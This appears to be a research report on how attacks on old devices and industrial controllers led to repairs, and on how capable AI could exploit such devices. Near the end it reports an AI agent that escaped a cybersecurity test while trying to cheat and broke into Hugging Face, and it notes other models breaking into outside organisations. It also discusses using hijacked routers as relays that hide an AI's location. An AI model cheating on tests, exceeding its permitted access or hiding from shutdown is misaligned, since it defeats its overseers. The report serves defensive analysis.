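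| Case | What failed | Harm | What changed, and how soon | Share of similar equipment reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep and other Chrysler cars, 2015 | Open port on the radio's mobile connection | None outside research | Carrier closed the port within days, then a recall | 98.6% of 1.4 million cars in two years |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 and 2016 | Hijacked control software, then malware that sent valid commands | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours, then part of Kyiv for about an hour | Crews restored power by hand within hours | Unknown |
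| St. Jude pacemakers, 2016 | Weak protection on the radio link | None known | New firmware after a year | Offered to about 465,000 American patients |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Remote login that needed only a password | Main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast stopped for five days | Binding rules after three weeks | Operators of about 100 major pipelines |
| Unitronics controllers, 2023 | Default password "1111" | Defaced screens, a two-day disruption in Ireland | Owners took controllers offline within weeks | About half of those exposed |
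| Polish energy plants, December 2025 | Default passwords behind weakly protected firewalls | Ruined controllers, one turbine briefly stopped | Official advice after a month | Unknown |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Controllers reachable from the internet | Lost pressure, flooding, stopped pumps | Official advice within days | Unknown |

### The Jeep recall

In July 2015, Wired described how two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, had taken control of a moving Jeep from miles away. They got in through the radio, which had its own mobile connection and accepted commands on one port without authentication.

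The carmaker had known about the port for 18 months. FCA US (2015), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, told the regulator that an outside tester had found it in January 2014. As with Xiongmai's cameras, new products got the fix first. The company closed the port on new cars from July 2014, but owners of 2013 and 2014 models got no update until 16 July 2015, days before the story came out.

Publicity sped up the rest of the response. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration received the researchers' report on 20 July (NHTSA, 2015) and asked for a formal recall the next day. On 23 July the mobile carrier closed the port on every affected car in the country, without owners having to do anything. CISA's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015) identifies the carrier as Sprint. FCA US said closing the port removed the known risk of long-range hacking. The company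 agreed to the recall but denied that the flaw was legally a safety defect.

The recall itself was slower but reached nearly everyone. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), 38% of the cars had been dealt with by October 2015, 68% by January 2016 and 98.6% by July 2017. These figures include some cars that turned out not to need the fix. A carmaker can find its customers through vehicle registrations, dealers can install the update, and American law requires the carmaker to pay for it.

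The same supplier, Harman, made radios for other carmakers, so NHTSA spent five months checking those too. Hackett (2016) reports in *Jeep Hacking Defect Found Not to Affect Volkswagen and Audi* that the other carmakers' cars had extra barriers that blocked the attack.

General rules took much longer. United Nations Regulation 155 requires carmakers to show that they manage cybersecurity risks before they can sell a model. The EU applied it to new models in July 2022 and to all new cars in July 2024, nine years after the Jeep story. Like the consumer device laws, it doesn't cover older products. The United States doesn't use this approval system.

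### When the repair is also dangerous

In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm betting against St. Jude Medical's shares, publicised security flaws in the company's heart implants. Abbott bought St. Jude a few months later. In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved new pacemaker firmware, which a clinic could install in about three minutes.

Based on earlier updates, the FDA estimated a 0.003% chance that the update would completely disable a pacemaker. Updating all 465,000 would therefore be expected to disable about 14 (465,000 × 0.00003), while there were no known attacks on patients. Doctors could reasonably advise some patients to wait, particularly those who can't survive without a working pacemaker, so low take-up of the update would be poor evidence of neglect. Since 2023, American law has required makers seeking approval for new connected medical devices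 to have a plan for security updates, but it doesn't cover most devices approved earlier.

### Grid attacks ten years apart

In December 2015, intruders who had spent months inside the networks of three Ukrainian power companies used the operators' own software to open circuit breakers and cut power. They also overwrote the firmware of converters that linked substations to the control room. Operators could no longer close the breakers remotely, so crews drove out and closed them by hand. A year later, malware called Industroyer blacked out part of Kyiv by sending breakers ordinary commands in the grid's own protocols.

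The second outage suggests that the first had not led to enough repairs within a year, though it hit the national transmission company instead of the regional companies attacked the first time. Russian hackers caused another outage in Ukraine in October 2022. A country at war can't easily replace its substations, so Ukraine may be a harsh test of whether attacks lead to repairs.

Poland had ten years to learn from the first attack. On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by the national incident response team, describes how they got in. Each farm had a firewall that accepted remote logins from the internet with only a password. Behind it, most of the farms had controllers with default passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto one type, which then restarted endlessly. Its maker,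 Hitachi, had added a signature check for firmware, but none of the farms whose controllers supported it had switched it on. (The check also had a flaw that could have let the attackers around it.)

The farms kept generating electricity, although the grid companies could no longer control them remotely. CERT Polska says that even losing all 30 farms wouldn't have destabilised the grid that day.

At several farms, the attackers used a known default login to wipe the computers that displayed the substation's status. Where the password had been changed, they tried to guess it and failed, and the computer was not wiped. This is unusually direct evidence that changing default passwords, the standard remedy for Mirai, also works on industrial equipment, at least against attackers in a hurry.

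### Pipelines got rules and water systems did not

In May 2021, criminals got into Colonial Pipeline's network through an old remote-access account and locked files on its office computers. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and drivers across the south-eastern United States queued for petrol.

Three weeks later the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which had relied on voluntary guidelines, ordered major pipeline operators to report attacks and review their defences. In July it ordered specific protections, including separating office networks from pipeline controls. Operators complained that some of the detailed demands didn't suit industrial equipment, and in 2022 the TSA switched to setting goals that each company could meet in its own way. Unlike the device laws, these directives cover equipment that private companies already use. A company can keep an old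 controller if it can protect it by other means.

No such rule existed for water when attackers calling themselves Cyber Av3ngers broke into Unitronics controllers in November 2023. They displayed a message saying they had chosen the controllers because they were made in Israel. One victim was the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Forescout's *Better Safe Than Sorry* also lists a brewery, a public aquarium and a Czech factory. Forescout, a security company, thinks the attackers worked by hand and that a simple script could have reached every exposed controller of this kind. The FBI and other agencies later reported that the group, which they tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had also written its own control programs for the devices. The agencies warned that the controllers may carry other companies' names, a problem that had also hampered the Xiongmai recall.

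The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued an order earlier that year to strengthen water security. SEJ's *Hacks on U.S. Water Supply Follow Years of Warnings and Neglect* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew the order in October, after Republican-led states and industry groups sued. The attack on Aliquippa came about six weeks later, and the agency did not reinstate the order afterward.

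On 7 April 2026, EPA (2026) and three other agencies warned of new Iranian-affiliated attacks on water systems. In late July, attackers struck more than 30 systems in Minnesota. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes an operator in the small city of Braham finding that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers had logged in to two old models of Rockwell controller, changed their network addresses and set new passwords, which locked out the utilities. At least one organisation also found changes to its control programs.

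American intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible, officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The harm was limited. Braham asked residents to save water and had its plant running again within hours, and some utilities told customers to boil water as a precaution. In *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, Willson (2026) quotes a former official who said the missing protections had been known for decades.

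Two Democratic senators introduced a bill on 10 August that would let the EPA require utilities to fix weaknesses. Republicans and the industry have long opposed such requirements. The Republican chair of the relevant committee called the attacks frightening but said utilities needed more resources.

The contrast with pipelines probably has more to do with the number of operators and regulators' legal authority than with danger. The TSA could issue emergency orders to about 100 large pipeline operators. The United States has about 150,000 water and wastewater providers, many with tiny budgets, and the EPA's authority to regulate their cybersecurity was in dispute.

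### Whether owners took controllers offline

Scans can show whether owners disconnected controllers after the Unitronics attacks. The table uses the same half-life as the earlier scan comparisons. The later figures come from Forescout (2026) and from Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2*, *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* and *CISA Alert* (all 2026).

| Exposed equipment | Counted by | Period | Change | Half-life |
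|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitronics | Forescout | November 2023–February 2024 | Over 1,800 to 937 | About 10 weeks |
| Unitronics | Censys | June 2025–March 2026 | 1,697 to 1,649 | About 18 years |
| Rockwell | Forescout | March 2020–June 2026 | 7,814 to 4,169 | About 7 years |
| Rockwell | Forescout | June–August 2026 | 4,169 to 4,407 | Rising |
| Rockwell | Censys | April–July 2026 | 5,219 to 4,148 | About 11 months |
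| Red Lion | Censys | June 2025–March 2026 | 2,639 to 2,303 | About 4 years |
| All industrial equipment | Forescout | June 2017–January 2024 | 120,000 to 110,000 | About 50 years |

Exposure of Unitronics controllers fell quickly after the attacks but then stopped falling. Censys recorded an increase in the first half of 2025 and almost no change in the next nine months. The jump from Forescout's count of 937 to Censys's 1,697 makes it unlikely that exposure kept halving, but it doesn't prove that the controllers came back, because the two companies count differently.

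Owners seem to respond mainly to attacks in their own country. Forescout found that exposure in Israel started to fall in early 2022, around the time of the first attacks on Unitronics devices there. In the United States it started to fall only at the end of 2023. Forescout thinks the Aliquippa attack could have been avoided if American authorities had paid attention to the Israeli cases.

There's little sign that the lesson spread to other makers. The number of exposed Rockwell controllers had been falling slowly for years, yet attackers still found enough targets in July 2026, 32 months after Aliquippa. Forescout's long series, most of which predates the Unitronics attacks, shows uneven progress. Exposure of all industrial equipment fell 47% in the United States but rose 82% in Spain and 58% in Italy. The number of exposed devices using Siemens's S7 protocol more than doubled. SANS Internet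 Storm Center found about 30,000 more industrial systems online worldwide over three years starting in 2021. Some of these increases may have come from scanners getting better at recognising equipment.

The fall in Censys's Rockwell count after the April 2026 warning is more encouraging, though part of it may not be real. Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, explains that many controllers connect through mobile modems that drop on and off the network. One snapshot found 1,512 American controllers, while a month of collecting found 2,810. Cheek also found decoys among the results, and sites with several devices at neighbouring addresses. A sample of 434 addresses contained about 285 separate installations. A utility that scans its own network once and finds nothing may have missed a controller because the modem was offline.

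Direct warnings to owners had mixed results. Forescout reported some exposed Schneider and Wago controllers to CISA, then checked these makers' devices a year later. About half of the reported controllers were unchanged, 30% had gone offline, and the other 20% had closed the industrial port but were still reachable in other ways.

### Why plants keep equipment for decades

Replacing a home router takes a few minutes, but replacing a controller in a treatment plant is a larger job. Engineers have to rewire its connections to pumps and sensors, convert its program to run on a different model, and test what happens when each sensor fails. They may need to repeat much of that testing after a firmware update. In plants where a failure could kill someone, an inspector or certifying body may have approved a particular combination of hardware and software, and changing either can require a new approval.

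The need for downtime also delays fixes. Suppose a chemical plant stops for maintenance once every four years and can update its controllers only then. A fix released at a random time waits two years on average, even if the maker wrote it in a day and the plant's owner is eager to install it. A water utility can sometimes update one pump while another runs, but a small utility may have no spare pump and no engineer of its own. It may also not know about some of its controllers. Forescout suspects that many exposed devices arrive inside packaged units, which a contractor installs and connects to the internet as part of its standard setup.

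Old equipment also stays in use because it still works. Rockwell stopped selling the MicroLogix 1100 in 2022, and Forescout expects no more patches for it. It was one of the models attacked in July 2026. Some much older Rockwell controller families use a protocol that the usual scans miss. Cheek found 41 addresses in the United States that responded using that protocol, and thinks a controller from the 1990s could still be running a sewage pumping station.

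The protocols are harder to fix than any one device. Modbus, a common industrial protocol, dates from 1979, when a controller and its operator's terminal typically shared a cable inside the plant. A Modbus command contains the number of the device, a code for the action, the place in memory to change, the new value and a checksum to catch transmission errors. Nothing in the message proves who sent it, so a controller will normally obey a correct command from anyone who can reach it. Industroyer exploited the same weakness in grid protocols. Secure versions exist, but the equipment at both ends has to support them, and upgrading one controller doesn't protect the others on the line that still use the old version.

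### Protecting equipment that nobody can patch

The controller can't distinguish legitimate users from attackers, so its owner has to control who can reach it. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to take controllers off the public internet and put a gateway in front of them. An engineer logs in to the gateway, ideally with a password and a second proof of identity, and the gateway connects the engineer to the controller. The owner can also set a firewall behind the gateway to accept traffic only from a short list of known machines. These measures work with controllers of any age, and the owner can patch the gateway without stopping the plant.

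But the gateway becomes the thing to attack. The Polish wind farms had gateways, and the attackers went straight through them.

Private mobile networks have a similar weakness, although Forescout recommends them because they keep modems off the public internet. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an attack through one. The attackers used their access to a wind farm to take over a router on the grid company's private network. They scanned the network, found a controller at a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people, and logged in with its default password. After exploring for a week, they stopped controllers inside the plant, which shut down a steam turbine. Operators restored the controllers from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

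Every device on the network could contact every other, which a setting called client isolation prevents. CERT Polska found that the risky configuration was common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere, so companies that thought they had isolated their equipment may need to check that they have.

Physical barriers are harder to get around. Many controllers have a key switch that, in the "run" position, blocks changes to the program and firmware. Somebody must visit the site to turn it, which is inconvenient for a utility with 60 pumping stations. A data diode is a one-way link that lets a plant send readings out but blocks incoming commands, so operators can use it to monitor the plant remotely but not to control it.

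If all of this fails, staff who know how to run the pumps by hand can limit the damage, as the Ukrainian crews did. The FBI and EPA recommend practising manual operation.

### Whether danger made repair faster

Physical danger led to the widest repair of products already sold. The Jeep recall reached 98.6% of the cars, while Xiongmai's apparently reached no cameras. The TSA's directives also followed the attack that prompted them far sooner than any consumer device law followed Mirai. The recall and the directives both support the repair link, and the recall also supports the reach link.

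Danger made less difference to how quickly organisations responded. Sprint closed the Jeep's port within days, but Deutsche Telekom was updating routers two days after an attack that endangered nobody. Operators closed more than 90% of vulnerable time servers in two months, whereas owners of Unitronics controllers took down only about half in a similar period. The better predictor of speed is whether one organisation can reach the equipment and would suffer if it did nothing. Danger seems to help mainly by giving a regulator the power to make such an organisation act, as NHTSA did with Fiat Chrysler. Small water utilities faced danger but had little money for repairs and no regulator able to compel them, and their record looks more like that of home cameras.

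These comparisons rest on a few famous cases, which probably make repair look more common than it is. Journalists and officials write at length about an attack that leads to a recall or a new directive, while an attack that changes nothing may get a paragraph in a local newspaper. The early attacks on Unitronics controllers in Israel, for example, would hardly be known abroad if the same devices hadn't failed in Pennsylvania.

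Some attacks are never recorded as attacks. Contractors were working at the Polish heating plant when its turbine stopped, and the company first assumed they had made a mistake. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew about the attacks on the wind farms, and it needed more than three months to reconstruct what had happened. A similar attack on its own could easily have been recorded as human error.

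Officials sometimes report an attack that may not have happened. In 2021 officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that a hacker had tried to poison the town's water, and the story was regularly cited to argue for regulation. The FBI later said it couldn't confirm an intrusion, and a former city manager blamed an employee's error. Security can also improve without an attack. Forescout found that the number of exposed devices running two flawed pieces of networking software had fallen sharply, with no evidence that anyone had attacked them. Some of the drop in exposed Unitronics controllers after the Aliquippa attack might have happened anyway, since the number exposed worldwide was already falling.

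## What AI systems can do with old devices, and how defenders have responded

A capable AI could use old devices much as criminals do, to flood targets with traffic, hide where an attack comes from, enter home and company networks, and control equipment. It could hardly run itself on them. How much danger old devices add depends on whether AI makes these existing uses easier and whether defenders can use the same AI to fix the devices first.

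### What a hijacked device is worth

In June 2026, the security research group XLab found a botnet called AryStinger on more than 4,000 outdated routers, mainly two D-Link models. ThaiCERT's *AryStinger Botnet Malware Found Taking Over More Than 4,000 Older D-Link Routers* (2026) reports that the botnet's operators could use a router to scan other networks, relay traffic, intercept the owner's traffic and redirect their browser. Some of the flaws the operators exploited dated from 2013 and 2016.

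An AI might find four thousand routers more useful as relays than for flooding a target with traffic, since they are too few to produce a record flood. If the AI ran in a rented data centre, it could send each command through a different home's router. Its victims would see connections from thousands of ordinary households, which are hard to block and don't reveal where the AI is.

José Luis Ricón argues on Nintil that data centres matter more than household devices. He points out that an AI with a botnet would still have its core in a few places, where people could attack it. Relays weaken this point somewhat because they can make the AI harder to find, and people have to find it before they can switch it off.

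Spreading the core over household devices would make it extremely slow. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, needs about 140 gigabytes of memory. If each hijacked camera could spare 128 megabytes, about 1,100 cameras could hold the model, each storing one slice. But every token, a word or part of a word, must pass through all the slices in order. If each hop between homes takes 20 milliseconds, one token takes 22 seconds, and a 300-word paragraph of 600 tokens takes more than three and a half hours. Ricón estimates that GPT-3 could write one in about 10 seconds. The cameras could work on many paragraphs at once, but each would still take hours, and the chain would break whenever somebody unplugged a camera.

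Carl Shulman objected that an AI could spread its computation without losing too much efficiency, but this applies better to powerful computers than to old devices. Another reviewer of Ricón's essay, Niccolò Zanichelli, cited a simulation in which training large models over the internet was only 1.3 to 3.5 times slower than usual. The slowest setup had 64 data-centre processors in eight cities. Shulman's other point was about secretly seized data-centre capacity, and Ricón took it as a further reason to secure data centres.

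Some of the smaller models that would weaken Ricón's argument already exist. According to Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, published in July 2026, most of today's AI systems can carry out attacks automatically, and some capable ones run on personal computers. A hacked desktop might therefore be able to run a model that carries out useful attacks, but a ten-year-old video recorder still couldn't.

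### How well AI systems attack networks

Botnets already repeat known attacks automatically, so AI matters most if it can break into devices that existing malware can't. That requires both finding a flaw and developing an exploit, which is a working attack that uses the flaw.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons. The model could turn individual flaws into steps of an attack and join them into a complete attack.

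The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model in two ways. The first used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

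AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to complete a long series of steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier AISI study of seven models, found that performance on the ranges rose steadily each time the computing budget was multiplied, with no sign of levelling off.

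The table adds results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and for two OpenAI models that the testing company Irregular compared in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network) | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts |
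| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower (industrial equipment) | Mythos Preview, first version | No successes |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| FrontierCyber (real products) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 226 challenges |
| FrontierCyber | GPT-6 Astra | 86 of 226 challenges |

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so some of the newer Mythos's improvement on The Last Ones may be luck. Its success on Cooling Tower is more striking because no model had finished that range before. The first version got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office systems, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

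Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network because the model starts with network access, nobody is defending the ranges, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. They therefore don't closely resemble a bank's network, but they may resemble that of a small water utility with no security staff.

Irregular's FrontierCyber test uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database program and one in an up-to-date mobile device. It solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular had rated hard but only 30% of the medium ones, so the ratings don't reliably show which challenges are hard for an AI. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, and Astra did not break into any fully hardened target, but an old camera with a default password is among the easiest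 devices to break into.

OpenAI had already raised its assessment of the danger in August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model.

AI has improved much faster than old devices have been repaired. AISI estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend and solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the test can no longer measure the best models well. AISI doesn't claim that the pace will last. If the pace did last, the length would grow more than 20-fold in the 21 months that Axis needed to issue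 half of its patches for network cameras.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, mostly of building exploits. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It found much less evidence of a leap in detecting flaws. The startup AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found only one flaw, which was minor, after the maintainers had already used other AI tools.

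Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's main improvements were fewer false alarms and more accurate ratings of how serious each flaw was. Fewer false alarms matter because people have to check each report. Curl is probably a misleading example for old devices, because hardly any camera firmware has been examined as closely as curl, and the easy flaws may still be there.

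### Tests and attacks closer to household devices

*VEXAIoT* (Swinea, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) tested AI directly on weaknesses in connected devices. One AI agent looked for weaknesses and another exploited them, in ten scenarios on two practice systems that their developers made insecure on purpose. The study shows that AI can automate such attacks under controlled conditions. But both systems are public, and the models may have read solutions to them during training, so the results are weak evidence of how well AI would attack unfamiliar devices.

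*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough (2026)* used agents on real firmware. An agent read a firmware image, worked out which open-source projects it probably contained, searched their public source code for unknown flaws, and checked whether the same code was in the firmware. This could make the old libraries in cheap products much easier to attack, because an agent can study readable source code instead of the compiled program on the device.

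The agents still needed a lot of help. They could not reliably tell real flaws from false ones until a person made them test their findings, and in one case the device's behaviour showed that an agent was wrong. The agents also needed people to buy devices and handle Bluetooth equipment. An attacker has to do the same work, at least for device models that are hard to simulate, so attacking a rare controller may get easier much more slowly than reading its code.

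Prices for the AI itself are falling, but estimates vary widely. Marcus Hutchins, who triggered WannaCry's kill switch, calculates on MalwareTech that each full takeover of AISI's simulated company cost between $8,000 and $42,000 with Mythos. He says criminals could hire several people for that money. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a run with the same budget of 100 million tokens at about $85 with two older Anthropic models, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download. Mythos may have cost more per token, and Hutchins doesn't seem to have counted the discount that providers often give for text a model rereads.

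The cheaper models also made less progress. But on simple puzzles that DeepSeek's model solved every time, it cost an average of 28 cents each, compared with $12.50 for an Anthropic model released five months earlier. If finding a way into an obscure controller ever becomes that cheap, having few users will no longer protect it.

Documented attacks have been cruder than the tests. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, according to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools. But the attacker got in through login pages that owners had left exposed to the internet with weak passwords and no second proof of identity, not through any flaw in the firewalls.

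That works out at about 15 firewalls a day, while Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours without any AI. AI seems to have helped more after the firewalls were breached. Their settings contained passwords and a map of each company's network, which an attacker of low to medium skill used to get into several companies' networks and copy their full databases of logins. Ordinary hardening still worked against this AI-assisted attacker, who usually failed and moved on where companies had patched their systems or closed unneeded ports.

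A botnet called TuxBot had similar limits. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that its developer had used a language model to write much of the code and had left the model's safety warning in it. About 70% of the botnet worked, including the part that guesses passwords from a list of 1,496 logins, compared with 62 in Mirai's list. Most of the code for exploiting software flaws was broken because the developer hadn't checked the AI's work, but Unit 42 repaired several features with a few requests to a language model.

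Botnet operators often choose old flaws for which someone has already published a working attack, as Akamai notes in its account of a Mirai campaign against D-Link routers. They don't need AI to discover these flaws, but AI could increase the number of device models for which a working attack exists.

### What defenders fixed in 2026

The restricted release of Mythos gave some defenders a head start. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents Project Glasswing as a way to secure the world's most critical software with the model before others had similar tools. The project offered participants up to $100 million in credits. Palo Alto Networks said AI models, including Mythos, did a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks.

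Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations published. The number was 142% above its 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Some of this increase probably came from more spending on finding flaws, and organisations often publish flaws well after finding them. Publishing a flaw also doesn't repair the affected devices, so these numbers don't measure how many computers remained vulnerable.

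Glasswing was deliberate hardening, because nobody had to suffer an attack first. Like the response to Heartbleed, it suggests that a convincing warning can be enough to make organisations with skilled staff act. The benefit to old devices is much less clear, and Glasswing could make some of them less safe. When developers fix a flaw in a shared library, attackers can study the fix to work out how to attack products that still contain the old version. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* describes a team that quickly reproduced hundreds of flaws from public information. A browser that updates itself will usually have the fix before attackers can exploit the flaw, but an end-of-life router with the same library won't receive it.

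The head start was also short. AISI found that the best downloadable models in mid-2026 performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, downloadable models would have matched it between August and November 2026, though AISI warns that downloadable models may not repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, writes that by June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, thought it was no longer possible to keep these abilities from malicious users.

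In July 2026, an AI agent based on two OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone ordering it to (The Star, *When AI goes rogue*, 2026). It had been on the internet unnoticed for days. The agent was trying to cheat on the test, and the harm was small, so the break-in was close to the clumsy early incident that the hardening claim predicts.

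Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, said on the podcast ChinaTalk that models had already escaped from their test environments inside OpenAI before the break-in, and that the company thought it had fixed the problem. Saxe had no inside knowledge of the incident. But if his account is right, OpenAI did not fix the problem adequately after smaller incidents, even though it had money, expert staff and full control of the system. He blames the pressure to release new models quickly, and thinks that stronger isolation and human monitoring, both well-known measures, would have prevented the break-in.

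The public incident prompted at least one other company, Anthropic, to review its own systems, and it admitted that its models had broken into three outside organisations. This is useful evidence that incidents lead to repairs, but only in AI companies' test environments, because the incident gave nobody a reason to replace a router.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Hackastrophe*, the economist Robin Hanson expects a bad few years. He argues that developers have long known how to write fairly secure software but were in too much of a hurry to do it. Most software survived because people had to work hard to find its flaws. AI removes that protection, and security experts tell Hanson that flaws are much easier to exploit than to patch. He expects companies to eventually rewrite their software with AI's help, but there is too little secure code to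 teach AI to do this well straight away.

Hanson thinks that until then, customers and app stores will drop many programs and features because they are too risky. That would be hardening in response to harm, but it would come after capable AI arrived, and the hardening claim is about what happens before. A reader replied that defenders can use AI to watch traffic and block an attack before it does serious damage, even if the flaw remains. This might protect a company with a monitored network, but few households have anyone to watch their traffic.

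Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron also expect attackers to gain first. They wrote in October 2025 that AI was turning rare expertise into something average criminals could buy. But they describe a possible later stage in which developers use AI to find and repair flaws before releasing software, and organisations patch the programs they run without waiting for the maker. They call all of this speculation. The later stage resembles Buterin's "endgame" of cybersecurity, except that it could extend to software already in use.

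By July 2026, Schneier was more worried about who would have these tools. Skilled professionals usually learn rules and norms along with their skills, but AI gives dangerous abilities to people who have learned neither. He claims that small open models, especially when used in groups, are just as good as the leading ones. AISI's measurements of individual models don't support that, but a lag of four to seven months behind the leading models does little to protect a camera that will stay online for another five years.

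Hutchins thinks people overestimate AI-assisted attacks. A computer placed on the internet with nothing on it can receive hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day, and such attacks were fast long before AI. In 2003, the number of computers infected by the worm SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, and a language model is slow by comparison. Criminals also tend to choose whatever is cheap and reliable, and they can already buy malware, stolen logins and access to company networks from other criminals.

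Hutchins's evidence on company break-ins supports the same conclusion. The average time attackers took to move from the first computer to another, or to gain higher privileges, fell to 29 minutes in 2025. But it had been falling since at least 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so AI may not be the cause. Hutchins says that basic precautions, such as limiting which accounts can log in where, work against fast attackers whether or not those attackers use AI.

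Other security professionals were also calmer than governments that spring, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users still needed people to direct the models and check their findings.

Some of this evidence is out of date. Hutchins relied on the first version of Mythos, which failed in seven of its ten attempts to take over AISI's simulated company. The newer version failed in four, and GPT-6 Astra has since solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's real-world challenges as its predecessor. His point about criminals' habits is less dated. Saxe also thinks that attackers still rely mainly on tricking people and on known flaws, while defenders have used AI to fix tens of thousands of flaws.

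Old devices, though, are at risk even if attackers use only known flaws. Hutchins may be right that AI adds little to attacks on a router with a published flaw and no update, because the router is already easy to attack. Hanson's argument matters more for industrial controllers and rare products, which have been safe mainly because few people studied them. Schneier's later stage could help with both kinds of device, but only if somebody can install the AI's patches.

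### Patching devices that makers no longer support

Even if an AI finds a flaw in a discontinued router and writes a correct fix in an hour, someone still has to build firmware for the exact hardware version, test it, get the router to accept it, and install it on routers in people's homes.

AI could help a great deal with building repairs. It can read compiled programs, and tools such as the one in *Match & Mend* can already change a flawed function without the maker's source code. Testing repairs is harder to automate. The agents in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* were sometimes wrong about a flaw until they tried it on a real device, and a mistaken repair could stop a router from starting. Wang and colleagues listed 894 unsupported models from just three makers, so buying even one of each to test would be expensive, and some models have several hardware versions.

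If a router accepts only firmware signed by its maker, it won't install even a perfect patch without that signature. Programming skill won't get an AI past a sound signature check. The AI might find a flaw in the check, but attackers could use the same flaw to install their own firmware.

Defenders could also use the router's original flaw to get in and fix the running program. This needs no signature, but many routers store their programs in a read-only format, so the fix would disappear at the next restart. Doing this without the owner's permission is illegal in many countries. The FBI got a court's permission before it cleaned the routers that Volt Typhoon was using.

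Mass repairs would do some damage too. If an AI-made patch worked on 99.9% of the roughly 1.17 million flawed D-Link devices that Wang and colleagues counted, it would still break nearly 1,200, and somebody would have to pay to replace them. Schneier and colleagues raise the same problem for companies that patch products without the maker's approval. It is unclear who would be liable for a bad patch, whether other software would still work with it, and whether the owner has the right to install it.

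These obstacles are much smaller where one organisation runs its own systems. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several AI models to search a test copy of their own research platform for flaws. They found and fixed an error in its cloud settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. They didn't need a manufacturer to sign the fix, and they could decide when to apply it. Internet providers are in a similar position with the routers they manage. They could use AI to find flaws in those routers or to write filters that protect older equipment behind them.

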